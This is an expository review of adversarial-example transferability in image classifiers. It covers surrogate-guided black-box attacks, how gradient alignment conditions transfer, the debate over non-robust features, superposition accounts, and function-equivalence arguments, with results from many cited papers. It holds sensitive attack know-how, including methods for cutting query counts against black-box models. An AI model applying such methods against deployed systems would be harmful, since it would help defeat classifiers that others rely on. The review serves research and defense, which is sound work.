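According to the probe formula for label-only attacks on a 224 by 224 colour image, an attacker needs about 2,400 probes to estimate the boundary's normal with a cosine of 0.1. If a surrogate's gradient already has a cosine of 0.1 with the normal, the attacker gets an equally good estimate without any queries.

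The simplest hybrid starts a query attack from a transferred perturbation. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) does this with a label-only attack on ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the pictures needed no more than 12. The average remained high because a minority of pictures still needed thousands.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, instead use the surrogate throughout the search. Their attack changes how Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack picks its sideways moves. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, keeps only its sideways part p, and mixes this with a random sideways direction η:

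new direction = (1 − w) · η + w · p

The attacker scales every direction, including the mixture, to length 1. The weight w sets how closely the attacker follows the surrogate, from not at all at w = 0 to completely at w = 1. Brunner and colleagues used w = 0.5. With this setting, a poor surrogate slows the search but doesn't stop it, because the random part still explores other directions.

They tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a randomly chosen target label for each and an L2 limit of 25.89. Smooth random noise and the surrogate's gradient each contributed to the improvement:

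| Attack | Success within 1,000 queries | Success within 15,000 queries | Median queries until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2% | 31% | 6,263 |
| With smooth noise | 3% | 40% | 5,541 |
| With smooth noise and surrogate gradient | 8% | 63% | 3,406 |

The surrogate's gradient therefore brought a larger gain than smooth noise, though most targeted attacks still had not succeeded after 1,000 queries. The gradient also did not always help. After 2,500 queries, the attack had succeeded on 14% of pictures with the gradient and 15% without it.

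More recent hybrid methods learn from surrogate models before the attack begins. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which learns what successful perturbations tend to look like on surrogates, then adjusts part of what it learned using the target's outputs. This requires extra training and still depends on some similarity between surrogate and target.

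Surrogates also save queries when the target returns scores, as Yan and colleagues found using surrogate gradients. GFCS, the attack in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022), first tries the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If that fails, it picks a random direction from the span of the gradients of the surrogate's scores, the small subspace of changes that affect those scores most directly. With a single surrogate, GFCS needed only "a handful" of queries to find perturbations within its L2 limit. Since every search direction came from the surrogate, the paper concludes that the networks it tested must be very similar in some important sense.

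## The geometry of transfer: aligned gradients and nearby boundaries

Attacks such as GFCS work only if the surrogate's gradient points at least roughly towards the target's decision boundary. The direction can be very rough, because the larger the permitted perturbation, the less accurate the direction has to be.

### How much alignment an attack needs

Suppose the attacker moves an image a distance ε along the surrogate's loss gradient. The target's boundary lies a distance m from the original image and is flat nearby, so the target's own gradient points straight at it. Only the part of the move that lies along the target's gradient brings the image closer to that boundary. This part has length ε·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack therefore transfers if

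cos θ ≥ m/ε

This cosine is the gradient alignment of the two models. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with perturbations of L2 length 5. The surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away along the attack direction. If the target's boundary is equally far away, the attack transfers when the cosine between the two gradients is at least 1.64/5, or about 0.33 (an angle of about 71 degrees). Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in MNIST's 784 dimensions and 0.003 in 150,528 dimensions, so the gradients must be aligned much better than chance but don't need to be close to perfectly aligned.

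On ImageNet, attacks transfer with much less gradient agreement. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The average cosines were only 0.01 to 0.04, and they called the gradients almost orthogonal. Yet most adversarial images made on one network fooled the others. Both can be true under the condition above because the cosines were still 4 to 15 times what chance would give, and the perturbations were very long. The table shows the perturbations' length multiplied by the alignment, assuming 224 by 224 images with values from 0 to 1, alongside the error rates Liu and colleagues measured.

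| Perturbation | L2 length | Predicted movement towards another network's boundary | Errors on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, optimised on one network | about 2 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0% to 16% |
| Long, along one network's gradient | about 36 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 75% to 93% |
| Long, random noise | about 36 | about 0.1 | 14% to 33% |

Brendel's and Rahmati's groups used DeepFool to measure how far a typical image is from an ordinary ResNet-50's boundary, and found a distance of only about 0.1 to 0.2. This would explain why the long gradient perturbations fooled other networks on most images and the short ones on very few. Random noise falls in between, partly because half of all random directions lead away from the boundary.

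The calculation is cruder than this agreement suggests, because the boundary isn't flat over such distances. Liu and colleagues took one photograph of an anemone fish and plotted the five networks' labels in the plane spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The networks' boundaries lay close together, and they were nearer to the photograph along the gradient than along the random direction. But they were also nearer in the direction opposite to the gradient, even though moving that way would only have made a linear network more confident in the correct label. VGG-16's region for the correct label also had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked, so a short perturbation ending there would fool only VGG-16.

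The same plot suggests why targeted attacks transfer so poorly. Each network assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels across the whole plane, so a single step along the gradient has little chance of reaching a chosen label. When Liu and colleagues optimised images on one network to get a chosen label, another network gave them that label at most 5% of the time.

### Three factors that affect transfer

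Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a similar condition from the loss. If the target's loss ℓ is roughly linear near the image x, an L2 perturbation of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises it by

Δℓ ≈ ε · S · R

The two factors are

S = ‖∇ₓℓ‖

R = (∇ₓℓ̂ · ∇ₓℓ) / (‖∇ₓℓ̂‖ · ‖∇ₓℓ‖)

where ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss. S is the size of the target's gradient, and R is the gradient alignment. A white-box attacker has R = 1, so R is the share of the white-box effect that remains after transfer. If the loss must rise by γ to cause an error, the boundary is at a distance of about m = γ/S, and the requirement ε·S·R ≥ γ becomes R ≥ m/ε, as before. For an L-infinity limit, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. What matters then is how often the two gradients agree in sign, with more weight on the numbers to which the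 target is most sensitive.

The third factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss at the image:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

The averages are over surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. V does not appear in the linear formula, but it matters for attacks that take many steps. Such an attack climbs to a peak of the surrogate's loss, and if V is large, that peak may exist only because of the particular sample the surrogate was trained on.

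Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on MNIST 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on a separate 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used six learning algorithms, including logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks, each in a simple and a complex version. The simple versions had shallower decision trees or stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training.

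Among the models with usable gradients, the simple version always had a smaller S than the complex version and resisted white-box attacks better. It was also the better surrogate on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Surrogates with a high V transferred worse. When the surrogate's and target's gradients were more closely aligned, the perturbations computed on the two models tended to be more similar, and the black-box error rate tended to be closer to the white-box rate. The main findings also held for DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled harmless or malicious, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app.

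A simple surrogate thus helps because its gradients align better on average with other models' gradients, and its loss has fewer peaks specific to its training sample. These comparisons hold only between versions of the same algorithm. For example, logistic regression had the largest S of all the models but was not the easiest to attack.

### Smoother surrogates on ImageNet

Those tests used small models on two-class tasks, but large image networks show a similar pattern. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in the perturbation size used in adversarial training. They used these surrogates to attack Swin-B, an ordinary transformer, with the momentum method and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The success rates include images that Swin-B misclassifies even without an attack.

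| L-infinity limit in the surrogate's training | Success on Swin-B |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% |

A little adversarial training more than doubled the success rate, but further adversarial training removed nearly all of the gain. Jiang and Chen also measured how steady the gradients were by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradients at copies whose pixel values were randomly changed by up to 1/255. The average cosine similarity was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for a typical adversarially trained one. An attacker who follows a steady gradient is less likely to be misled by details of one network.

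Steadiness can't be the only factor, or the success rate would not fall so early. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains the peak as a trade-off in which adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, but strong adversarial training also makes its gradients less like those of other networks. In one of its CIFAR-10 tests, the best surrogates were networks trained specifically to be smooth, even when another surrogate had been trained by the same method as the target.

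Other evidence points to both factors. In a regression, *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) finds that gradient similarity and curvature each help predict how accurate a network remains under a transfer attack. A regression can't show that alignment causes transfer, but *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) tests this by training networks to have less similar gradients, which reduced transfer between them on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

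Gradient alignment at the original image is nevertheless a poor predictor of whether an attack on that image will succeed against the target. Jiang and Chen tested this with DI, an attack that randomly resizes the image at each step. Resizing changes the surrogate's gradient and therefore its alignment with the target's. The change in alignment at the original image did not predict whether resizing would alter the attack's outcome for any of eight surrogate–target pairs. The average change over all ten steps predicted it for all eight pairs, but only weakly, with a median correlation of 0.22.

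*FlyHack* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch in small convolutional networks trained for comparison with models of a fly's visual system. The convolutional networks' gradients had an average cosine of −0.08, yet half of the attacks transferred. This is weak evidence because there were only 24 attack results, but it is a reason not to treat the first-order condition as a strict requirement.

### How many directions two networks share

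The condition also limits how many separate directions an attacker can use. Tramèr and colleagues proved that at most 1/α² (rounded down) mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient. The number of such directions also can't exceed the number of dimensions.

The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. If the gradient is scaled to length 1, the squares of its components along any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If each component is at least α, each square is at least α², so there can be at most 1/α² directions. The attacker reaches this limit by choosing k perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient.

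With a flat boundary at distance m and perturbations of length ε, a direction works if its cosine with the gradient is at least m/ε. The limit is therefore (ε/m)², and doubling the permitted length allows four times as many directions. (The paper prints the ratio for α upside down.)

Tramèr and colleagues built such sets of directions on one MNIST network and tested them on another, with perturbations of length 5. The table shows averages per image. The last column gives the success rates of random mixtures of the directions.

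| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool surrogate / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% / 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% / 63% |

More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Only about one in seven transferred between the convolutional networks. Neural networks therefore don't always share a large set of transferable directions, and the paper's often-quoted figure of about 25 dimensions applies to one pair of simple networks.

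Individual directions are a hard test of transfer. With 44 directions, each has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the surrogate's gradient. A step along one of them may barely cross the surrogate's boundary, so a small difference between the networks can keep it from fooling the target. A mixture with positive weights is closer to the gradient than the least aligned direction in it, which probably explains why so many mixtures fooled the convolutional target when so few single directions did.

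The formula gives only nine directions for the average distance of 1.64, compared with the count of 44. The surrogate in this test had fewer layers, and its boundary may have been closer. An average of squares also gives great weight to the most vulnerable images, some of which had more than 200 directions. Curvature may also account for part of the difference, since the formula assumes a flat boundary.

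### How far apart the boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the gap between two models' boundaries. From each test input, they moved in a straight line until one model's label changed, continued until the other's did, and recorded the distance between the two points. They did this along adversarial directions, towards the nearest input of another class, and towards random inputs. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained on MNIST or DREBIN.

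For most pairs of models and most directions, the two decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. This was true even in directions that weren't adversarial. For instance, in the direction from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the starting digit, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. The main exception was the support vector machine, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was because of how their version handled ten classes.

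The decision boundaries of two neural networks were on average 0.32 apart in the adversarial direction. An attacker who moves 1.64 to cross the surrogate's boundary therefore needs to move about 1.96 to cross the target's as well. If the target's nearest boundary is also 1.64 away and flat, this implies an alignment of about 0.84, well above the 0.33 that a perturbation of length 5 requires. This is a rough estimate, because it treats averages as if they described a single image.

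When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. The total of 2.27 was still less than half the permitted length, so attacks still transferred. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had mostly spoiled the gradients that white-box attacks follow and had hardly moved the boundary. That conclusion applies to the adversarial training of the time. Rahmati and colleagues later tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose boundary was about 17 times as far away as that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

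An adversarial image that stops right at the surrogate's boundary has no margin to cover the gap between that boundary and another network's. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, made such images with a white-box version of HopSkipJump and tested them on 100 other networks that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. On average, the images fooled only 8% of the networks for MNIST and 36% for CIFAR-10.

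The results also varied widely between original images. In another test on CIFAR-10, Katzir and Elovici made matching images on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Among the images that fooled at least one target, the results matched across the two surrogates only 27% of the time. They concluded that an attacker who must not fail even once should not rely on transfer. Their evidence supports this for images right at the decision boundary, but they did not test the larger perturbations that transfer attacks normally use.

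The MNIST images fooled random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, 74% of the time. Demontis and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the forests' trees often split the digits at a threshold close to pure black or white. One tree labelled a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A target can therefore be easy to fool even if its boundary is very different from the surrogate's.

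### Vulnerable models that don't share weaknesses

Two accurate but vulnerable models don't necessarily share adversarial inputs, but Tramèr and colleagues found a case where they do. They used linear models, which add up weighted pixel values, and quadratic models, which can also use products of two pixels, to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. They proved that, for this task, any accurate model of either kind is vulnerable to a shift from the average digit of one class towards the average digit of the other. A shift of length 4 lowered the linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and the quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%. It also fooled a convolutional network, which the proof doesn't cover, on 24% of the digits.

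They then altered the digits so that the assumption failed. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of these pixels identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear model can't compute a product, so it doesn't use the pixels and relies on the digit's shape, while the quadratic model relies on the product.

Both models remained easy to fool. An ordinary gradient perturbation fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, although more than 60% of adversarial inputs had transferred between the two kinds of model on unaltered digits. The attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models. The task is artificial, but it shows that attacks do not transfer between models just because both are vulnerable. The models must also rely on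 similar patterns, and the experiment does not explain why separately trained networks usually do.

An attacker can also prevent transfer between ordinary networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, looked for images that fool one network and spare another. Their attack maximises

L* = λ₁ · L(attacked network) − λ₂ · L(protected network)

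where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims. Ordinary adversarial images made on an ImageNet ResNet-50 fooled it 99.87% of the time and VGG-16 50.28% of the time. With the new loss, the rates were 99.63% and 0.58%. Results for other pairs of ImageNet networks were similar.

The first-order condition suggests why the attacker loses so little by doing this. To leave the protected network's loss unchanged, the attacker removes the part of the perturbation that lies along that network's gradient. If the cosine between the two gradients is c, the remaining part is √(1 − c²) times the original length. For c = 0.04, the highest average that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet, more than 99.9% of the length remains. Even for c = 0.84, about 54% remains. An attacker can therefore find perturbations that don't transfer, even between networks similar enough for ordinary attacks to transfer.

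To do this, the attacker needs good information about the protected network. When Wang and colleagues used a stand-in of the same design, their ImageNet images still fooled the real protected network 21% to 31% of the time. The stand-in may have been unusually close to the original, because they made it by resetting the original's last layer and retraining. In a black-box version, they queried both networks and trained a classifier to predict which perturbations would fool which network. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images fooled the attacked network 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the class, and the protected one 12% to 18%.

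## Why separately trained models share the same weaknesses

The geometry shows how similar two networks must be for an attack to transfer, but not why networks with different starting weights, training samples or designs become that similar. One explanation is that they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. Another is that they store more features than they have room for, and the data lead them all to crowd those features together in the same way. Networks trained on the same task may also compute nearly the same function, including its errors, however different they are inside.

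### Fragile patterns in the data

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many of these patterns do predict the label but that small changes to the input can reverse them, which is how adversarial perturbations work.

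They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change δ for every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

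A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the input slightly. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.01 on average in pictures of cats and −0.01 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each animal. If the values follow a normal distribution, the sign of the measurement identifies the animal correctly 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts each measurement by 0.02 toward the other animal's average swaps the two averages, and the sign is then wrong 97.7% of the time.

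To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a new class and used a white-box attack to push an ordinary network's prediction towards it, changing the image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. They then labelled the image with the new class. In one version they picked the class at random, and in the other they used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

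| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The new networks were never trained on a recognisable frog labelled "frog", yet they classified many real frogs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained something that real frogs also have.

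Faint traces of robust features can explain part of the result for random labels. A perturbation towards "frog" may add a slight green tint, for example, and a network could learn from that. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that such traces can account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. The version with the next class's label is more reliable evidence, because a network that learned from the visible content would label real dogs as frogs. When Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, the CIFAR-10 network scored only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. When they made the training set with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, and the network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

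To connect these features to transfer, they trained networks of five designs on a next-class set made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often adversarial images from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each design. The designs that learned more from the altered images were also fooled more often, and the pattern held for targeted attacks. The account predicts this, since a design that readily picks up the ResNet-50's fragile patterns should share its weaknesses. But five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles the ResNet-50 for some other reason might score high on both measures.

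### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that not every adversarial perturbation contains useful features. His attack pushed one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 towards a new label while keeping ten others, trained from different starting weights, on the original label. He tested the resulting images on a newly trained ResNet-18, then repeated the next-class experiment with them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later used a similar approach to spare a protected network.

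| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new images fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they didn't transfer, and a new network trained on them scored only 2.5% and 2.8% on real images. These accuracies are below chance because the new network learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. On shifted test labels, it scored 75.9% and 70.8%.

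Nakkiran's result refutes the claim that all adversarial examples are features, which Ilyas and colleagues say they never made. In a reply printed with his article, they added the result to their plot of learning against transfer and found that it lay on the same trend line. This slightly strengthens their explanation of transfer, but the new point is not fully independent evidence. Nakkiran's attack removes whatever other ResNet-18s would classify as the new class, and a pattern that ordinary networks ignore can hardly teach a network to recognise ordinary images. His result links transfer to learning but doesn't settle whether both come from the data or from the way such networks learn.

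Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. Memorising the wrong labels then put sharp bends into its decision boundary, so that a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image.

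His other objection is to the definition. For any robust feature, one can write down a function that agrees with it on every real image but gives the opposite output right next to each one. The definition counts that function as a useful, non-robust feature, so every data set has such features, and we learn nothing about a data set from the fact that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition allows constructions that don't match the intuitive idea, but they answer that networks trained on such artificial features wouldn't have generalised to normal images as theirs did. That is a fair answer, but it means their case depends on the experiments and very little on the definition.

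### Features that help only one kind of training

If non-robust features were real properties of frogs and dogs, they should also help networks that learn from images without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They used a construction from Ilyas and colleagues to make two sets of images, one containing only the features of an adversarially trained classifier (the robust ones) and the other containing only the features of an ordinary classifier (the non-robust ones). They trained each kind of network on each set separately, fitted a simple linear classifier to what the network had learned, and divided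 its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the same kind of network was trained on normal images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with ordinary supervised training and 0.141 with the diffusion model. For robust features, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. Across all four training methods, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

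Adversarial images also transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 when all three had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, not "real" features.

Their results narrow the earlier account of transfer more than they refute it. Nearly all the classifiers in transfer tests learned from labels, and a shortcut that all label-trained classifiers take is enough to give them a shared weakness. But the results do count against the idea that the data alone determine the weakness. They also help explain why shared pretraining mattered so much among the deepfake detectors in Mamede and colleagues' study. Mamede and colleagues suggest that shared data may lead different designs to learn the same non-robust cues,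 but they measured neither gradients nor internal features.

### Interference between crowded features

A rival explanation starts from the way a network stores its features. A layer that outputs d numbers is a d-dimensional space, and many researchers treat each feature as a direction in it. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular. Superposition means that the network represents more than d features, so that some of their directions must overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction scaled to length 1, then projecting the layer's output h onto the direction of feature j gives

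vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from the others. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so the interference usually stays small. An attacker can make it large. Take 100 features in 20 dimensions, and suppose that any two overlap by 0.2 in one direction or the other, which is about as little as the geometry allows. The attacker leaves feature j alone and changes each of the other 99 by 0.05, up or down according to the sign of its overlap. The reading for feature j rises by

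99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99

which is almost as much as if the feature had gone from absent to fully present. If the 99 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the reading would typically move by only about 0.1.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used this mechanism to explain transfer. In their artificial task, the input lists evidence for each of several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The correct label can be recalculated after any change to the input, which let them count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

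When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded. The best perturbation for turning class j into class k changes each piece of evidence for class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where w is the direction along which the network reads a class's score. White-box attacks found perturbations with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the network is linear and the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

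The transfer results are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together, then tested transfer between 45 pairs of networks in each condition. The networks in each pair differed only in their random seed.

| How the classes occur together | Attacks that transfer (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% ± 5% |
| In fixed pairs | 33% ± 18% |
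| With their neighbours in a ring | 98% ± 11% |

Training tends to keep features apart if they often occur together, because interference between them would cause the most errors. When the classes are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and the random seed determines which one a model learns. When the classes form a ring and each tends to appear with its neighbours, only one arrangement is best, apart from rotations of the whole layer. These rotations don't affect the attack, because the formula for the best perturbation depends only on the angles between directions, which stay the same.

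In the independent condition, networks of the same design, trained on the same kind of data to more than 95% accuracy, shared almost none of their weaknesses. Doing the same task well is evidently not enough for attacks to transfer.

### From toy networks to image classifiers

Whether image classifiers work this way is less certain. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they calculated how much each class's direction overlapped with the attack's direction, using the last layer's weights alone, and compared these overlaps with how far the perturbation pushed the image towards each class. They left out the original and the new class, which would have matched automatically. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. The two-dimensional network was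 also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3%.

For CIFAR-100, the correlation fell only from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. The pattern of overlaps was also very similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 in the CIFAR-10 networks, and similar-looking classes such as cats and dogs lay close together. This kind of agreement produced transfer in the artificial task. Even without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the CIFAR-10 network really used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. At the weakest penalty, where the correlation was 0.14, overlap between the classes explained little about the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

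Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. The network packs in more features when each one is rarer, so they could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that the network became more robust for a while when it arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features the network packed in. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features on average as the adversarially trained one.

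Gorton and Lewis tested real classifiers, using ImageNet ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained to withstand L2 changes of up to 0, 1, 3 or 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. Iterated attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last block of layers from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by slightly changing many features at once. But the one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so an attack can fool a network without activating many extra features.

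These ResNet-18 experiments test only whether robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition in a real model and measure the effect on its robustness, so they can't tell how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. Reconstruction error is also an indirect measure of superposition. They could think of no other reason for the error to fall, but adversarial training changes many things about a network at once.

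### Joining the two accounts

Adversarial training might reduce superposition because the network drops its fragile features and has fewer left to store. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this on the same kind of toy network. He made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity he tried, while the ordinary network dropped none at two of them. On this view, the two accounts describe successive steps of one process, in which non-robust features add to the crowding and adversarial training removes them.

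The result is neat partly because the set-up strongly favours it. Attacks during training could change an input by 10% of its average length, which is roughly 1 with these settings. No weak feature can exceed 0.2, so an attack could be several times the size of any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the four levels because adversarial training made the network drop more features at those levels. He acknowledges that a weak signal in a reconstruction task is only a rough stand-in for a pattern that predicts a label. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together, but not that they do in image classifiers.

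The two accounts also disagree about what makes a feature fragile, and combining them does not settle this. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the label.

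### Same function, different insides

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, begin with a simpler observation. Two networks that give the same output for every input must share every adversarial input, whatever happens inside them. Write the first network as an internal representation φ(x) followed by a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now build a second network that uses Q⁻¹φ(x) as its representation and Qᵀw as its weights, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so for any image x and perturbation δ,

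(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = w · φ(x + δ)

The perturbation therefore does exactly the same harm to both. But suppose that the attacker could add a perturbation r to the representation itself. In the first network this changes the output by w · r, and in the second by

(Qᵀw) · r = w · (Qr)

These generally differ. If Q is a random rotation and r is the most damaging perturbation for the first network, then the share of the harm that carries over to the second is the cosine of the angle between two random directions in H dimensions, where H is the size of the representation. This share averages 0 and has variance 1/H. Half the time it is negative, which means the perturbation pushes the second network away from a mistake. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so the share would typically be about 4% in either direction, and the chance that it exceeds 20% in either direction is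 less than 1 in 10,000.

Gupta and colleagues compared perturbations of images with perturbations of inner layers, using ten CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed and were each about 95% accurate. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that, added to the images or to one layer's output, would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. The image perturbations worked on other networks about as often as on the attacked one, or slightly less often. The layer perturbations worked just as well on the attacked network but rarely on any other, with occasional exceptions at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. Optimising against as many as seven networks at once didn't help them transfer. The L-infinity limits ran from 0.25 to 1.0. Unless the pixel values had been rescaled, even the smallest is far above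 the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10, which may partly explain why the image perturbations transferred so often.

Experiments on language models gave the same contrast, except that internal perturbations did transfer between models fine-tuned from the same original.

The proof is sound but assumes most of what needs explaining. Real networks don't compute identical functions, and Gupta and colleagues note that they may differ by more than a rotation. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of test images, but they can still disagree on altered images unlike any in the training data. Nakkiran's perturbations produce images on which such networks do disagree. The proof does show that attacks can transfer between networks whose internal coordinates don't resemble each other.

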